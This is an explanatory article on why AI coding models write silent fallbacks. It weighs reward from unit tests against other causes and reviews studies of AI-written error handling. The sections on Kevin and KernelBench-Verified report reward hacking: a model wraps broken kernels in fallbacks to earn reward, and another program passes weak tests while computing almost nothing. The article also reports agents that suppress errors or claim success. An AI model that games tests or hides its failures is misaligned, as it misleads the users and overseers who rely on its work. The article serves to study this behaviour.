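# Why AI coding models write silent fallbacks: test-based rewards and the rival explanations

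## What a silent fallback is and how a coding model is trained

Coding models are language models that write and edit computer programs. Developers mostly use them through agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot, in which the model reads a project's files, writes code, runs it, reads the output and tries again. Where an operation might fail, the models tend to write code that catches the failure and continues with a substitute, such as a zero, an empty list or invented sample data, so the person running the program sees no sign of trouble. By the autumn of 2025, many of these developers were complaining about this habit.

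A fallback is a default, placeholder or simpler method that code uses when an operation fails. It is silent if the code doesn't notify the user or the part of the program that asked for the result. Nobody disputes that models write silent fallbacks, but people disagree about why. Many developers blame training in which automatic tests score the model's code. Others point to human raters who prefer code that runs, to the tutorials and public code that models learn from, or to agents' tendency to produce something that looks helpful when they are stuck.

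A small example shows what is at stake. An online shop looks up its prices in a database table called `products`, and the function that does the lookup has the name slightly wrong:

```python
def get_price(db, item_id):
    try:
        row = db.query_one("SELECT price FROM product WHERE id = ?", item_id)
        return row["price"]
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

When a query refers to a table that does not exist, the database code raises an exception, a signal that an error has occurred. The exception passes from each function to the one that called it until some code catches it. If no code does, the program stops and prints what went wrong and where. Here the `except` line catches the exception and the function returns 0. The checkout code has no way to distinguish this 0 from the price of a free item, so it adds 0 to the bill for every item in the shop.

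The fail-fast version is shorter:

```python
def get_price(db, item_id):
    row = db.query_one("SELECT price FROM product WHERE id = ?", item_id)
    return row["price"]
```

It contains the same mistake, but the first call stops with a message like "no such table: product", and whoever ran it can correct the name in a minute. Failing fast means stopping and reporting an error as soon as an assumption breaks.

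The longer function also contains a swallowed exception, an error that a program catches but neither handles properly nor passes on. A swallowed exception and a silent fallback can occur together, but either can occur alone. Code that catches an error and does nothing swallows the exception without supplying a substitute value. The expression `prices.get(item_id, 0)`, which returns 0 for any item missing from `prices`, is a silent fallback that involves no exception. Writing a warning to a log file is only a partial remedy, because the caller still receives the 0. A job that logs each failure and moves on can fail on all ten thousand records and still report success.

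### Three forms

Complaints about fallbacks lump together at least three kinds of code, and one cause need not explain them all.

Often the model writes the `try` and `except` into its first draft of the price function, before any code has run, to handle an error that nothing in the task makes likely.

In other cases the agent adds the handler after seeing an error. It writes the code without a handler, runs it, gets the message about the missing table, and wraps the failing line instead of correcting the name. The finished file may be identical to one that had the handler from the start, so a reviewer needs the session record to tell which happened. The difference matters because general caution might explain a handler written before any error appeared, but it poorly explains one that hides a fault the agent has just read about in an error message.

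A silent fallback can also be a second, simpler algorithm that runs when the requested one fails. In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke describes asking Codex to group the pages of a wiki by topic. The Louvain method suits this task because it finds groups of pages with unusually many links among themselves. He writes that an agent given this task will usually also add a fallback, such as grouping the pages alphabetically by the names in their web addresses if the Louvain method fails. The program produces a grouping either way, so a user who is not careful may never learn which method it used. He reports the same behavior with spam detectors, where the agent adds a basic keyword check as a fallback for the more sophisticated method.

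Goedecke thinks the damage is worst in prototyping. An engineer preparing a change to a live product reads the code and can remove the fallbacks. Someone testing a new idea usually runs a benchmark without reading the code line by line, and the score may come from a simplified fallback instead of the intended algorithm. A backup algorithm also takes real work to write, so it is harder to explain as a mere habit than two lines of `except`. It looks more like an attempt to guarantee some output, although engineers of large services also build backup paths deliberately, and a model could have learned the practice from them.

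Some fallbacks are sound engineering. If the database drops out for a few seconds, the shop may reasonably show the last known price and label it as such. *The Agent That Refuses to Fail Loud* (2026), a tianpan.co blog post on AI systems in production, offers a usable standard: each fallback has to declare what it may hide and the limit beyond which it stops hiding it. A program may retry quietly when a server replies that it has had too many requests, but it should alert an engineer if the refusals continue past a set threshold. A backup model may cover a brief outage of the main one, but if it is still running after a set window, that counts as an incident. The price function does not meet this standard. It returns 0 for every possible error, including a misspelt table name, which waiting will not fix, and nothing counts how often this happens.

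Human programmers also discard errors on purpose. The personal site kenrinzero lists cleanup code whose result the caller has already decided to ignore, and retry loops in which a single failure doesn't matter. A count of caught exceptions therefore includes both good and bad code, so the higher count in AI-written code than in human code doesn't by itself show that the AI-written code is worse.

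### The stages of training

A coding model goes through several rounds of training before anyone uses it. Companies order and mix these rounds differently, but pretraining usually comes first. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or fragment of one) in an enormous quantity of text and code. The training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model. Nobody runs or grades the model's code at this stage. A base model that has just written `try:` and a database call will continue with whatever usually follows them in public code, so the explanation that silent fallbacks come from tutorials and public code concerns pretraining.

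Supervised fine-tuning continues in the same way on a much smaller, selected set of examples. These are requests paired with good answers or, for agents, recordings of whole working sessions. This is still imitation, so a model can copy fallbacks from the demonstrations just as it can from public code. An older model may have written the demonstrations, and the new model can then pick up its habits. Some developers also keep only the sessions whose final code passed its tests, which would let tests select for fallbacks before reinforcement learning starts.

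In preference training, the model learns from people's judgements instead of imitating examples. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The human-rater explanation for silent fallbacks concerns this stage. A rater who sees an error message from one program and a tidy result from the other may well choose the tidy result.

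Reinforcement learning (RL) on tests scores a model by running its code. Together AI, which rents out computing power for AI, gave an agent a positive reward only if it submitted a final answer that passed all the tests. After 200 steps of this training, the agent solved 42% of tasks at the first attempt, up from 23%, on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. Such a reward does not depend on how the code handles errors that the tests never trigger.

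How the score changes the model matters for everything that follows. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, explained it in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, using a mathematics problem. The model makes, say, a hundred attempts, and three reach the right answer. Training then makes every token in those three attempts more probable, including the wrong turnings along the way. In the simplest arithmetic, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and each attempt's advantage is its score minus the average of the group:

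advantage = score − average score

The average is 0.03, so the advantage is 0.97 for each successful attempt and −0.03 for each failure. That single number applies to the whole attempt, which Karpathy called "sucking supervision through a straw". Training therefore reinforces a needless `except` in a passing solution as strongly as the line that solved the problem. It discourages the same `except` in a failing solution, so over many tasks these effects should roughly cancel unless code with fallbacks passes more often than code without them.

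The common explanation is that code with a silent fallback passes unit tests, which are small automatic checks on pieces of a program, more often than code without one. A variant is that reinforcement learning (RL) teaches the model a more general habit of working out what its grader probably rewards and writing for that.

RL need not involve tests. Preference training also commonly uses RL, with the reward model as grader, and some researchers replace tests with a learned grader even for agents that repair software. *SWE-RM* (2025) argues that tests are useful as a reward only if they are high quality, and that unreliable tests mislead the training. It argues that a learned grader, by contrast, can read the agent's whole session and give it a finely graded score without running anything. Saying that "RL" causes fallbacks therefore doesn't specify what did the scoring.

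The last possible source of fallbacks is the instructions a model receives in use, which don't change its weights. The maker of a coding tool puts a text called the system prompt before the user's request, and a line in it asking for robust code could lead the model to write fallbacks. However, the instructions recommended in OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* forbid broad `try`/`catch` blocks (other languages' equivalent of Python's `try`/`except`) and "success-shaped fallbacks", and require errors to surface explicitly. OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model from early 2026, contains the same rule. A company has little reason to write such a rule unless its models break it without the instruction, so the guides are evidence against the prompt being the main source of fallbacks, at least in OpenAI's recent models. They don't show what the hidden prompts of other tools contained in 2025.

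According to the stuck-agent explanation, earlier training inclines the model to hand over something that looks finished, and an obstacle during the task triggers that tendency.

These accounts can all be partly true. RL can only strengthen behavior that a model already produces at least occasionally, so even if test-based rewards strongly encourage fallbacks, the model must first learn to write them in pretraining or fine-tuning. The disagreement is about which stage raises the rate of fallbacks the most.

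### Who has blamed what

In a post published on 26 September 2025, Goedecke said his "best guess" was that the habit is an artifact of reinforcement learning (RL), because code with fallbacks is more likely to succeed in training. He mentioned a hidden system prompt or a deliberate choice by the companies as alternatives. He had also come across a Reddit thread in which users of the coding tool Cursor made the same complaint and blamed RL, so his post and the thread are not independent evidence. According to the thread, repeating "DO NOT WRITE FALLBACK CODE" several times in the prompt can suppress the behaviour.

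The best-known statement followed on 9 October, when Karpathy (2025) wrote on X that he did not know what the companies were doing to their models "during RL", but that the models were "mortally terrified of exceptions, in any infinitesimally likely case". He jokingly asked for signatures to a model welfare petition calling for better rewards in cases of exceptions. He also posted a spoof division function with so many precautions that it ends by reporting a division "without known trauma". The post doesn't mention unit tests, though people often cite it as if it blamed them. "During RL" could refer to training with a test suite, a reward model built on human ratings, or some mixture, and the call for better rewards fits all of these equally well.

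In an interview with Patel later that month, Karpathy said he had found coding agents of little use for building nanochat, a compact program of about 8,000 lines that trains a small chatbot from start to finish. They were "way too over-defensive", he said, and kept adding try-catch statements as though for a production system, when he was content for his code to rely on certain assumptions. He also said that the models misread his code because they remembered too well how people on the internet usually do things. For instance, they kept trying to get him to use a standard component for coordinating several graphics processors after he had deliberately written his own. He didn't explicitly apply this pretraining explanation to the try-catch statements, but it accounts for them at least as naturally as RL does.

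A third developer wrote on an online forum about AI that RL trains models away from code that fails in easily detectable ways, such as a crash or a failed unit test, and that models have almost universally learned to write functions that catch a database error, log a warning and return 0. The developer made the same complaint about smaller habits, such as checking whether an object has an attribute that it must always have, or supplying a default for a dictionary entry that should always exist. A reader added that models which ignore an instruction to avoid such code can often find and repair it if told to go back over their changes. If that is right, the models can recognise the fault, so lack of skill doesn't fully explain why they write such code.

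None of the three offers an experiment, such as comparing a model before and after a stage of training or training two copies with different rewards. They have wide experience of the symptom and a plausible mechanism. The timing lends the mechanism some support. In a year-end review excerpted by Willison (2025), Karpathy described RL from automatically checkable rewards, which includes RL on tests, as the major new training stage of 2025, and the complaints date from the same year. But practical coding agents also arrived in mid-2025, according to Goedecke. Developers were suddenly looking at far more model-written code than before, and would have noticed an old habit as readily as a new one.

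When Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, introduced its model SWE-1.5, it wrote that models have no incentive to write high-quality code if the only rewards are checks of correctness such as unit tests. It listed "excessive try-catch blocks" among the results. Cognition has first-hand experience of such training, which the other three do not claim, but it was also presenting its own training environments as an improvement. Its claim is also weaker than the popular one that tests create or strengthen the habit of writing fallbacks. If tests never penalise needless handlers, the model keeps whatever habit it learned in pretraining. The popular claim requires code with fallbacks to score higher than code without them.

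## How much more often AI code hides errors than human code

Incident reports show that coding agents hide errors, but not how often, because people rarely report sessions that went well. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examined 16,586 problem reports on GitHub and confirmed 547 safety failures. Agents that could not complete a task often suppressed errors or claimed success instead of stopping. Human programmers suppress errors too, so finding out whether AI code is worse requires running the same check on AI and human code.

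*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) compares AI and human code most directly. Its scanner, also called AIRA, reads source code without running it and checks for 15 ways a program can conceal a failure, 13 of them automatically. It rates a finding high if the code clearly conceals a failure, medium if the code is ambiguous in a risky way, and low if it contains a fallback that may be acceptable in context. Parris ran the scanner on 955 files from AI agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and 955 human-written files matched for language and size.

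The AI files had 1.80 times as many high-severity findings per file as the human files (0.435 against 0.242, from totals of 415 and 231). The per-file ratio was 2.27 in Python (0.293 against 0.129), 1.86 in JavaScript (0.682 against 0.367) and 1.42 in TypeScript (0.319 against 0.224).

An earlier pilot with 300 files on each side found a weaker and less consistent difference, with an overall AI-to-human ratio of 1.32. In JavaScript the rate was 0.54 for AI files and 0.17 for human files, while in Python the rates were nearly equal, at 0.11 and 0.12. In TypeScript the human rate was higher, at 0.32 against 0.15, but Parris noticed that one file accounted for 22 of the 32 human findings. Without that file, the human rate fell to 0.10. Because one file could reverse the result for a whole language, the ratios by language deserve little weight.

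Parris attributes the clearer TypeScript result to the larger study's stronger human sample. In Python, however, the human rate hardly changed between the two studies, while the AI rate rose from 0.11 to 0.293. Parris doesn't explain that increase.

### Where the excess lies

Parris also published counts for six of the 13 automated checks:

| What the check looks for | Pilot: AI | Pilot: human | Larger study: AI | Larger study: human |
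|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swallowed exceptions | 61 | 43 | 263 | 185 |
| Scattered fallbacks | 14 | 12 | 33 | 35 |
| Return values that blur "nothing there" and "failed" | 7 | 9 | 30 | 32 |
| Degraded results presented as reliable | 11 | 7 | 43 | 45 |
| Background tasks that nothing supervises | 15 | 28 | 80 | 96 |
| Safety rules relaxed outside live use | 6 | 8 | 23 | 13 |

Among these checks, AI code exceeds human code mostly in swallowed exceptions. The larger study found practically no difference in fallbacks or ambiguous return values. In Parris's separate audit of six company systems, the scanner rated every fallback low and every ambiguous return value medium. If it rated them the same way in the larger study, neither check can have contributed to the ratio of 1.80.

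AI models may still write silent fallbacks more often than people do. The shop's price function is both a swallowed exception and a silent fallback. AIRA would presumably count it under exceptions, because AIRA's fallback check is a rough rule for substitutes scattered around a program. That rule could also easily miss a backup algorithm of the kind Goedecke describes. The counts suggest that AI code has more of the fallbacks that begin with a caught exception, but they provide little evidence about other kinds.

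AI code swallows exceptions 1.42 times as often as human code in both the pilot and the larger study, which is less than the headline ratio of 1.8. Some of the remaining high-severity excess may come from checks whose counts Parris did not publish. One of these checks looks for code that reports success after a critical operation has failed. Parris's example of typical AI code has this fault. It is a function that fails to save some data, logs a warning and returns the status "ok".

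The counts by check are probably numbers of files, because the larger study's low-severity totals (65 and 66) are about twice its fallback counts, and in the company audit only the fallback check produced low-severity findings. If so, the scanner found swallowed exceptions in about 28% of the AI files and 19% of the human ones. Any explanation therefore has to show why a habit that humans also have is more common in AI code.

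### How well the comparison holds up

Parris, the paper's only author, built the scanner and designed its checks around the hypothesis that training on human feedback favours code that hides its failures. The severity ratings follow simple rules, and Parris does not report checking a sample of the findings by hand. These are serious weaknesses, but they don't easily explain the pattern in the table. The scanner applied the same rules to both sets of files, and a scanner biased against AI code should have flagged it more often on every check, but this one flagged human files more often for unsupervised background tasks.

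The choice of AI files is a bigger worry. They came from *AIDev* (2026), a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents. Parris used only merged (accepted) pull requests for the pilot, but the paper doesn't give the merge status for the larger study. This matters because projects reject a lot of agent code. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) found that projects had rejected 46.41% of the fixes proposed by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude in the same dataset. Reviewers may also have had needless handlers removed before accepting the rest of the code. Merged code could therefore contain fewer of these handlers than the agents first wrote. If the larger study included rejected code, that might help explain why its AI files scored so much worse than the pilot's, though the two samples could differ in other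 ways.

The pilot's human files came from projects whose last commit (a saved change to the code) was before January 2022, when few programmers had AI assistance. The larger study drew on a new pool of GitHub pull requests. Parris filtered out those that showed signs of AI involvement but gives no cut-off date, so some of the "human" files may contain unlabelled AI code. An "AI" file can also contain human code, because an agent's pull request can edit an existing file. Both kinds of mixing would make the real difference look smaller.

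Differences between projects could push the result either way. Parris matched files by language and size but not by what the software does, and a web service needs more error handling than a numerical library. The 955 AI files came from 135 projects, about seven each, while the human files came from 279 projects, with at most four each. A few projects with unusual habits could therefore strongly affect the AI result. Parris gives no margin of error for the ratio of 1.80. The evidence that AI code has somewhat more swallowed exceptions is stronger than the evidence for any particular ratio.

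A much larger study, *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), confirms that the fault is common in AI code. It examined 302,579 commits by five coding assistants in 6,299 projects. The researchers scanned each file before and after the commit and counted only new issues on lines the commit had changed, which largely avoids the problem of mixed files. Broad exception handling was the most frequent issue, with 41,374 cases, or 14.9% of the issues in Python. Two of the researchers inspected a sample of the issues by hand and judged about 86% to be real.

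One example from Liu and colleagues is a change Claude Code made to ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages. The new code tries to load a data file and ignores any error. A later commit fixed it within hours, so a study of the finished project alone would have missed it. But Liu and colleagues had no human commits for comparison, so we can't tell from their count whether people would have made the same mistake less often.

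### Missing checks alongside needless handlers

Other researchers have found the opposite fault, that AI code handles too few errors. *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025) compares 920 pieces of code from four models with human solutions to the same tasks. On average, 43.1% of the models' code was less robust than the human code. Some of it lacked a `try`/`catch` around file operations that needed one. The gap was wider for ordinary conditions, such as an `if` that tests an input, than for exception handling.

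*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) also found that code from ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder was generally simpler than human code, and simpler code has less room for checks of any kind. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) tested models from the same families and found that all three very often wrote Python functions that accept an argument but never use it, and therefore never check it.

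Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?* reports figures from CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review and sponsored the post. CodeRabbit scanned 470 public projects and reports 1.7 times as many bugs in AI code as in human code. The post also says that AI pull requests were almost twice as likely to check for errors and use defensive practices. Taken literally, that supports the complaint about too many handlers. But the post lists error handling among the problems with AI code, which suggests that checks were missing. This ambiguity makes the error-handling figure poor evidence for either side.

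Part of the conflict may come from what was studied. The reports of missing checks mostly concern older models writing single functions, whereas Parris and Liu et al. studied agents working on whole projects. The setting does seem to matter. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao et al., 2026) identified AI code in real projects through comments such as "generated by ChatGPT". It matched this code with human code of similar size from the same project, written before the first commit that showed signs of AI. This controls for project type far better than Parris's matching does.

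They found much smaller differences between AI and human code than earlier laboratory studies had, and they suggest that developers use AI carefully in real work. If so, developers may have removed some needless handlers and added some missing checks before the code reached the project.

A model can also commit both faults at once, because a handler and a check do different jobs. Suppose the shop's price lookup now fails fast, and a model writes the function that multiplies the price by the quantity:

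```python
def line_total(db, item_id, quantity):
    try:
        return get_price(db, item_id) * quantity
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

A customer enters −3 as the quantity. Multiplying by −3 raises no exception, so the handler never runs and the shop takes the price of three items off the bill. The function needed a check that rejects quantities below 1. Instead, it has a handler that runs only if something fails, such as the database lookup, and then makes the item free. A reviewer looking for missing checks would flag this function, and so would a scanner looking for swallowed exceptions.

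The handler is also much easier to write than the missing check. `except Exception` fits around any code, whatever might go wrong inside it. Writing the check requires working out that the quantity comes from a customer and shouldn't be negative. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) offers a similar explanation for why Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B often raised a generic exception where one specific to the fault would have been more useful. Choosing the specific one requires information about how the whole program handles errors, which a model may not have.

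One piece of code can be both a needless error handler and a case of missing error handling. Researchers at Columbia DAPLab built more than 15 applications with five coding tools in tests up to November 2025. They concluded that agents often add just enough error handling for an application to run from start to finish without crashing. In one journal app, when a request for an AI summary fails, the code catches the error and logs it in the browser's developer console, where ordinary users never look, while the screen keeps showing "Generating…". A count of error handlers would include this one, even though the app neither displays an error message nor retries the request. The researchers give no rates and no comparison with human code, so their work can't be used to estimate how often this happens or whether it is more common in AI code.

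Ordinary tests are unlikely to expose either fault. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that tests did not run 81.0% of the `try`/`catch` lines that agents added in Python, or 86.0% of those in Java. In Python, the tests also missed most other new lines. The gap between `try`/`catch` lines and other code was wider in Java, where tests missed only 16.1% of assignments, but the Java sample contains just 43 `try`/`catch` lines. These tests come from real projects and may differ from those that companies use in training.

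The mixture of faults counts against the explanation that training has made the models cautious, because a cautious programmer would check the quantity as well as handle errors in the lookup. A reward for programs that keep running, or a habit of writing them copied from public code, fits the evidence better. Either would encourage a model to add the error handler but not the check.

### Differences between models and over time

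If one stage of training were responsible, models with different training should differ in how many handlers they write. There is little data on this. Liu and colleagues found that the share of commits with at least one issue ranged from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini, but these rates cover every kind of issue. They also warn that people may use the assistants for different work.

*Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) compares models more directly, on 450 scripts for construction safety. GPT-4o-Mini included defensive error handling in 3.3% of its scripts, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 21.3% and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 23.3%. A sevenfold difference on the same kind of task suggests that the cause lies in how the companies trained the models, though it doesn't show which stage of training was responsible. Claude 3.5 Haiku came out in late 2024, before the wave of RL on checkable rewards that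 Karpathy dates to 2025, yet it included defensive error handling about as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. This is evidence against blaming the 2025 wave of RL for the whole habit, but only mild evidence, because Anthropic may well have used some RL on tests earlier.

The comparison in *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* also treats error handling as a merit and its absence as a defect, without separating handlers that report an error from handlers that hide one. *AppForge* (2025), a benchmark in which models build Android apps, likewise presents a GPT-5 program as an example of robust defensive programming. The program checks for missing values and opens a second settings screen if it can't open the first, though the task required neither. A developer annoyed by fallbacks might use the same program as an example of the problem.

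*Code, Commits, and Complexity in the GenAI Era* (Shakil, Brabrand and Denny, 2026) gives a rough view of change over time. It counted lines of error handling per thousand lines of code in the projects of 260 teams on a final-year university course. The median was 3.7 in 2022, 4.8 in 2023, 12 in 2024 and 13 in 2025. If AI tools caused the rise, most of it came in 2024, a year before the wave of complaints about fallbacks, and the models of 2025 added little.

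This is weak evidence. Shakil and colleagues did not observe which students used AI. The median was already 10 in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, although only 19 teams took the course that year. Later teams used more JavaScript and TypeScript, but the upward trend also holds among projects written mainly in those languages. The biggest problem for measuring hidden errors is that the count includes lines that raise an error as well as lines that catch one, so it would also have gone up if students had learned to fail fast.

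## How rewards from unit tests can favour fallbacks

The popular explanation holds only if programs with a fallback pass the tests more often than programs without one. Whether they do depends on what the tests check and what goes wrong when the code runs.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose the task is to write the checkout for the online shop. The training program samples 16 attempts from the model and runs each one in a sandbox, an isolated environment that here contains a copy of the shop's database. It then runs a test:

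```python
def test_checkout():
    total = checkout(db, ["mug", "lamp"])
    assert total >= 0
```

Each attempt scores 1 if it passes the unit tests and 0 if it doesn't. The training program then reinforces the attempts that scored above the average of all 16.

Suppose two of the attempts ask for a table called `product` when its real name is `products`. One fails fast, stopping with the error "no such table: product", and scores 0. The other catches the exception and prices the mug and the lamp at 0 each. Their total of 0 is not negative, so this attempt scores 1. Training then reinforces both the handler and the misspelt name.

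With a stricter test, such as `assert total == 34`, both attempts would score 0, because a pass-or-fail score treats a crash and a wrong answer alike. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, for example, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) gave 0 both to code that failed to compile and to code that produced incorrect output. With this kind of scoring, a fallback that prevents a crash raises the score only if it turns a failure into a pass, which weakens the common claim that tests teach models to avoid crashes in particular.

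### When a fallback turns a failure into a pass

Rewards from unit tests probably favour fallbacks most often when the tests are weak. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes a test for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. All the test inputs were positive, so a program could pass by returning its input. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned inputs of the tested shape unchanged and ran a proper implementation for any other shape. The program appeared to be 374 times faster than the standard version. In this case the shortcut was the main path and the proper implementation was the fallback, and the example comes from an evaluation, not from training. It still shows that a program can pass a test with narrow inputs while computing very little.

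A fallback can also pass because the sandbox lacks something the real system has. Suppose the shop gets exchange rates from a web service, and the sandbox has no internet connection. Code that lets the connection error through will crash in every checkout test, while code that falls back to a rate of 1 will pass every test that uses the shop's home currency. The fail-fast program gets a lower reward even though it contains no mistake. Once the shop goes live, the program with the fallback will charge 100 euros for a 100-dollar item whenever the service is down.

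Some tests are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) added generated tests to programming problems to catch wrong programs that would otherwise pass. On one problem, the new tests removed many of these programs and rejected almost no correct ones. On two others, they also caught wrong programs, but they required correct code to handle inputs that the problem had ruled out. If a test like that accepts a default value as the answer, it could reward a model for guarding against cases that can't occur. That would produce the kind of code Karpathy complained about, though the paper doesn't report which outputs these tests accepted.

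### The break-even point

Some tests punish fallbacks. Programmers write them to check that code reports an error when it should:

```python
def test_broken_database():
    with pytest.raises(DatabaseError):
        get_price(broken_db, "mug")
```

This test passes only if `get_price` lets the error through, so the version that returns 0 fails. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) calls tests like this exceptional behavior tests. Its system, ExCoder, gives a model an existing function and such tests, and the model adds the missing checks and `throw` statements. The tests suit this purpose because they contain the type of exception the programmer wants and an input that should trigger it. ExCoder uses them in prompts rather than in training, but the same tests could form part of a training score.

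How many of them would it take to stop fallbacks from paying? A simple formula gives a rough answer. Let

- e be the chance that an operation in the program fails in the sandbox,
- q be the chance that the tests then pass on the fallback value,
- r be the share of tasks whose tests require the error to surface,
- L be the pass probability that a fallback loses on those tasks.

On the tasks that don't require the error to surface, a program without a fallback fails whenever the operation fails, while a program with one still passes with probability q. The average gain from adding a fallback is therefore

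gain = (1 − r)eq − rL

The gain is also the difference in average advantage between attempts with and without the fallback, because the training program subtracts the same group average from both. If the gain is positive, training makes fallbacks more common.

In an invented example, an operation fails in the sandbox in 20% of attempts (e = 0.2), the fallback value satisfies the tests in 30% of those cases (q = 0.3), and a fallback lowers the pass rate by 90 percentage points on tasks that require the error (L = 0.9). If no task requires the error, programs with a fallback pass 6 percentage points more often. This gain disappears when the share of tasks that require the error, r, reaches eq/(eq + L) = 0.06/0.96 = 6.25%, or one task in sixteen.

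The break-even share depends heavily on e and q:

| Invented case (L = 0.9 throughout) | e | q | Share of tasks at which the gain vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 0.2 | 0.3 | 6.25% |
| Stricter tests | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.1% |
| Operations that rarely fail | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.7% |
| Faulty code with a nearly perfect substitute | 0.9 | 0.95 | 49% |

Nobody outside the companies knows these values for commercial training. The study of tests in agents' pull requests found that, in ordinary projects, tests don't run most of the `try`/`catch` lines that agents add. A handler that never runs during the tests can't turn a failure into a pass, so the tests neither reward nor penalise it, as in Cognition's weaker version of the explanation.

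The formula also treats a crash as the end of the attempt, but agents can often continue after one. An agent that sees "no such table: product" can correct the name, run the code again and pass even a strict test. If it has already wrapped the query in a fallback, it sees no message and may submit the mistake. For agents, then, e should count only the failures that would remain in the final submission, and failing fast has a benefit that the formula leaves out. That benefit depends on the model's ability to fix the errors it sees. If it can't fix them, a fallback may be its only way to pass.

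### Kevin, a model that learned to wrap faulty code

The clearest evidence that RL on tests can produce fallbacks in practice comes from Kevin, a model trained to write GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic in AI systems on graphics processors. For each task, taken from the KernelBench benchmark, the model received a working program in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. The model had to make the program faster by replacing PyTorch's operations with kernels it wrote in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language for GPUs.

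Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin-32B*, described the training in a blog post in May 2025. Some of them worked at Cognition, so the company had seen the problem at first hand before it complained about try-catch blocks in its SWE-1.5 announcement. Their early runs used small models such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has about 7 billion weights. Several of the habits that emerged were ways of avoiding the work. The model copied the PyTorch original, or inherited its code without changing it, or wrote a faulty kernel and wrapped it like this (in simplified form):

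```python
def forward(self, x):
    try:
        return my_cuda_relu(x)
    except Exception:
        print("Kernel failed, using PyTorch")
        return torch.relu(x)
```

The researchers' published example does print a message, so a person watching the console would learn of the failure. But the code that called the function would receive no sign of it, and the score did not depend on the message.

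The researchers' fuller paper, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, gives the score as

score = 0.3 + (PyTorch's running time ÷ the kernel's running time)

for a program whose output matches PyTorch's on random inputs, and 0 for any other program. A program that falls back to PyTorch runs at about PyTorch's speed, so it scores about 1.3. An honest kernel that works but takes twice as long scores only 0.8. Slow kernels were common. Before training, QwQ-32B, the larger model that the team later used, produced a correct kernel in 11% of its attempts on the evaluation tasks and one at least as fast as PyTorch in only 3%. The fallback therefore beat many working kernels as well as the broken ones.

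Under the formula, this is close to the most favourable case for a fallback. A weak model's kernels nearly always fail, so e is high. The substitute is the program that defines the right answer, so q is close to 1. No test required the error to surface, so r is 0.

The researchers add a further reason why such tricks spread. They saw reward hacking when the tasks were far too hard for the model. If none of its honest attempts works, a hacked kernel may be the only attempt with a positive advantage, and training reinforces it strongly. The effect is large because Kevin's training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores:

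advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose one of 16 attempts passes. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is √(0.0625 × 0.9375), or about 0.242. The successful attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, or about 3.87, and each failure gets about −0.26. Programs that use the sample standard deviation give the success 3.75 instead. If half the attempts had passed, each success would get an advantage of only 1.

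The division also removes the scale of the scores. If every other attempt in the group fails, a fallback that scores 1.3 gets an advantage of 3.87 and is strongly reinforced, exactly as an excellent kernel would be. If one other attempt is a working kernel twice as fast as PyTorch, which scores 2.3, the fallback's advantage drops to about 1.7. With eight such kernels, half the group, it drops to about 0.06, and training barely reinforces the fallback.

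Some training methods skip this division. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, only subtract the average score of the other attempts from each attempt's score. A lone success that scores 1 then gets an advantage of 1, and each of eight successes gets about 0.53, so the lone success counts for about twice as much instead of four times. They favour their method partly because it gives rare successes a stronger signal than subtracting the whole group's average does. The stronger signal helps on hard tasks when the success is genuine, but it reinforces a successful hack just as readily.

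Baronio and colleagues responded by moving to the larger QwQ-32B and tightening the checks. They gave a score of 0 to any program that contained `try` or `except` or used PyTorch's ready-made operations. This removes the incentive, because a program with a fallback now scores 0. It also bans legitimate exception handlers, which matters little in a GPU kernel but would be unworkable for a web shop. They don't report how often the wrapped kernels appeared before the ban, or what the ban achieved without the stronger model.

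On tasks that combined several operations, even QwQ-32B wrote kernels for the simple ones and left the most computationally demanding one, such as a convolution, in PyTorch. The outputs were correct, so testing them could not reveal this.

### Partial credit for code that runs

Test-based rewards can score some failures higher than others. CodeRL, an early system from 2022 for training code models with RL, gave a lower score to a program that crashed than to one that ran but returned a wrong answer. This scoring favours a fallback that prevents a crash, even when the value it returns is useless.

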